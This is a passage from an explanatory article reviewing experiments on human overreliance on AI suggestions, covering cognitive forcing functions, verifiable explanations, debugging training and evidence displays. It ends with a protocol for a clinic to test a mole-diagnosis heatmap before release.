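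Two versions of the interface showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each replacement. One also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Three other versions used what the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for steps such as checklists and pauses that interrupt quick judgements. One made participants choose before seeing the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them click a button to request it. Unlike the extra time in Rastogi's experiments, the 30 seconds passed before the AI's answer appeared.

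| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI, and overall performance did not improve. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the table implies that when its suggestion was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time if the suggestion appeared immediately and about 67 percent of the time with forcing functions. Forcing functions therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the AI's mistakes and lowered it by about 5 on its right answers. People seem to have become better at telling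 right suggestions from wrong ones, not just more sceptical of all suggestions, but right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so the loss cancelled most of the gain.

The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting. The choice matters in practice because a 30-second wait would add 20 minutes to Ruth's day if she had 40 photographs to review. Every group with an AI also saw explanations, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether people used the extra thought to examine the explanations or to look harder at the plate.

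Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use them often, but neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people dislike the designs that help them most. The evidence for this is partly correlational. People who trusted or liked a system more did worse when it was wrong, but some of them may have trusted it because they had not noticed its mistakes.

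The researchers also divided people by how much they enjoy mental effort and report that the forcing functions mainly helped those who enjoy it more. But the gains were similar for the ingredient alone. When the AI was wrong, correct choices rose from 8 to 29 percent among people who enjoy effort and from 9 to 26 percent among the rest. The claim depends on the full task, where people who enjoy effort improved by about 9 points and the rest by about 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in trust was clearer, as only the people who enjoy effort trusted the forcing designs significantly less.

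### Explanations that are easier to check than the task

Forcing people to think does little to make an explanation more useful. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an AI by weighing costs against benefits. In simplified form:

value of checking = chance the AI is wrong × chance that checking fixes the error × reward for a right answer − effort of checking

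Suppose the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, checking fixes every error, and a right answer earns 50 cents. Checking is then worth 10 cents, before accounting for the effort it takes. If a right answer earns 1 cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother. The user's estimate of the AI's accuracy matters as much as the reward. Someone who thinks the AI is wrong only 2 percent of the time would value a check at 1 cent, even with the 50-cent reward. An overestimate can therefore persist, because people who think an AI is very accurate have little reason to do the checking that would show they are wrong.

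The researchers tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but had no clear effect in smaller ones. This fits the theory, since solving a small maze takes little more effort than checking a path. When the explanation gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), it did not reduce overreliance at any size. It did not increase overreliance either, which counts against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation makes people trust an AI.

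In another study, the AI's suggested path through the maze turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw that version, and it requires a system that can already locate its own mistakes. Raising the bonus for each right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In the last study, people gave up more of their pay for highlighted paths than for written ones, and more in medium mazes than in easy ones.

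Vasconcelos and colleagues did not report underreliance, so their main results can't rule out general scepticism of the AI. An exploratory result makes this unlikely, at least in the large mazes, where highlighted paths raised people's overall accuracy. The AI was right four times in five, so people who simply rejected more of its answers would probably have done worse.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more broadly in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. A reader can verify where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. But highlighted phrases in a film review aren't enough to verify whether the review is positive, because the reader still has to weigh them against the rest of the text.

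Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether people and AI together did better than either alone. The teams did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. The teams also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did as well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and verification is a matter of degree, so a reader who disagreed about a few borderline cases would find a weaker pattern.

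Many explanations let people check only part of an answer. If a suggested path through a maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. A valid path to one exit does little to show which of three exits is nearest, while the shortest paths to all three would settle it. Ruth's heatmap does not let her check any part of the mole program's answer. If the program instead reported that a mole had grown by two millimetres since March and displayed both photographs with a scale, she could confirm the growth but not the diagnosis.

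Fok and Weld also argue that an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A path through a maze is equally useful whether the AI found it by searching or by luck. But Ruth also wants to know how the program will do on the next patient, which requires knowing how it reached its answer.

### Showing users the system's flaws in advance

Another approach is to correct users' estimates of a system before they start using it. This may replace one anchor with another, since a user who has just studied the system's mistakes could begin with too low an opinion of it. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a training exercise of this kind with 234 people, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones.

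Participants judged ten reviews, each time answering alone before seeing the AI's answer and the ten words that most influenced it. They then worked through eight training reviews and judged ten more. In the training, most participants "debugged" the AI by correcting its highlighted words and saying whether its answer was right, and received feedback each time. They saw the AI's good examples first, its bad examples first, or a random mixture. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

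The AI was right on eight of every ten reviews in the main task, but before the training, people in the three debugging groups thought it was right on only about six. They were already underestimating its accuracy, while the training, designed to expose the AI's flaws, was suited to correcting overestimates.

| Measure, debugging groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated right answers out of ten, good examples first | 5.92 | 6.07 |
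| Estimated right answers out of ten, bad examples first | 6.00 | 5.64 |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |

The exercise did not appear to help people tell right advice from wrong. They switched to right advice less often and were no better at resisting wrong advice. He et al. suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early lowered people's opinion of it, and they warn designers about anchoring. Their data provide little support for this, because the estimates moved only slightly in the direction a lasting first impression would predict, and the differences between orders were not significant.

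The debugging may not have caused the fall in reliance. The researchers found no significant differences in how much reliance changed across the groups, including the control group. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, so participants may simply have been tired by the second set of reviews.

The training also misrepresented the AI's accuracy. The AI was right on only four of the eight debugging reviews, and participants received feedback only on those eight. Anyone who learned from that feedback would have concluded that the AI was right about half the time. A lower estimate would then have been a reasonable response to misleading evidence rather than anchoring. Designers who want to show people where a system fails could avoid this by also stating how common such failures are.

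### Evidence in place of a rationale

A system can show users the material they need to judge its answer instead of arguing for that answer. Many people ignore such material when they have to follow a link, as more than half of the participants did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's answer in *Show me the evidence*. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, one of which was that a windmill can never generate the energy needed to build it. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents they could open with a click. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

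One group saw reasons for the AI's verdict, another saw reasons for its level of certainty, and a third saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty score. The AI was right on four of the eight claims.

| Shown with the evidence | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
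| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

All three groups told right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, using the right ones 37 to 39 points more often. Explanations did not detectably change how often people used wrong verdicts, although a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 8 points. People who read reasons did open fewer documents, so they reached similar decisions with less checking.

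Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence allowed people to judge the AI successfully. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show it because every participant had the evidence. The AI's certainty score also helped people choose, and "do more research" was an easy option because it carried no penalty. In pilot sessions, where people had to say whether a claim was true or false, several read the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so evidence that lets people check every answer can leave them with little need for the AI's answers.

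*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a link between low trust and use of evidence, but that finding comes from this same experiment, so it is not separate support. Participants also used their own shortcuts to judge evidence. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants treated documents with statistics as more credible.

Explanations can point to evidence in the question. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12 percent more often.

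This result is more useful than a general fall in acceptance because it concerns people moving away from their own mistakes. But the AIs wrote their own explanations, and the researchers did not randomly assign which ones cited clues. The better AIs may have cited more clues, or easier questions may have had clues that were easier to cite. Gor and colleagues also found that people trusted explanations containing quotations, while the features that predicted a right answer were coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question. A designer who added quotations to every explanation could therefore make wrong answers more persuasive.

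The game also shows a weakness of asking people to decide first. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other AI offered the right one, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5 percent of the time. The researchers call this confirmation bias. Some of these decisions may have been sensible, since two players who agree are often more reliable than one, but a team can also become anchored to an answer it has committed to.

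Another part of the game came closer to measuring what people thought each AI could do. Teams could mute an AI to stop it from answering on its own, but they had to decide without knowing what it would say next. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active. Still, most muting decisions came too late, after the AI had had a chance to lose the team points, and the few early ones were far too early.

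### Testing an explanation before release

A clinic could test a heatmap for the mole program before nurses use it on patients. With the following steps, the clinic could find out whether the heatmap affects anchoring or only raises or lowers estimates in general, and whether it helps nurses tell the program's right answers from its wrong ones or just makes them more sceptical.

1. **Include a group without explanations.** Assign nurses at random to see the program's answers with or without heatmaps. If the new version also adds a delay or a warning, give another group that change alone.
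2. **Use both orders.** Start half of each group with moles the program classifies well and half with moles it classifies badly. Give everyone the same mixed set at the end, so that fatigue affects all the groups alike. Then compare the gap between the two orders with and without heatmaps.
3. **Keep the accuracy realistic.** Use the program's own mistakes, at about the rate expected in the clinic. This makes the test larger. At 80 percent accuracy, 20 photographs contain four mistakes, so a clinic would need roughly 90 nurses per group for a good chance of detecting a fall in wrong answers accepted from 40 to 30 percent. Detecting an equally large change in the effect of order would take about four times as many.
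4. **Measure the estimate, confidence and reliance separately.** Before and after the session, ask how many of the next 100 answers will be right, both overall and for groups such as patients with dark skin. For each photograph, ask how likely the answer is to be right, which allows the clinic to calculate calibration and discrimination. Record how often nurses accept right and wrong answers as two numbers. Ask for the nurse's own diagnosis first only if the real interface will do so, because the question is itself a forcing function.
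5. **Set the standard for release in advance.** Decide how many unnecessary referrals the clinic would accept to avoid one missed cancer, and use that ratio to weigh the two kinds of error. Otherwise, whoever wants to release the heatmap can point to whichever error happened to fall.
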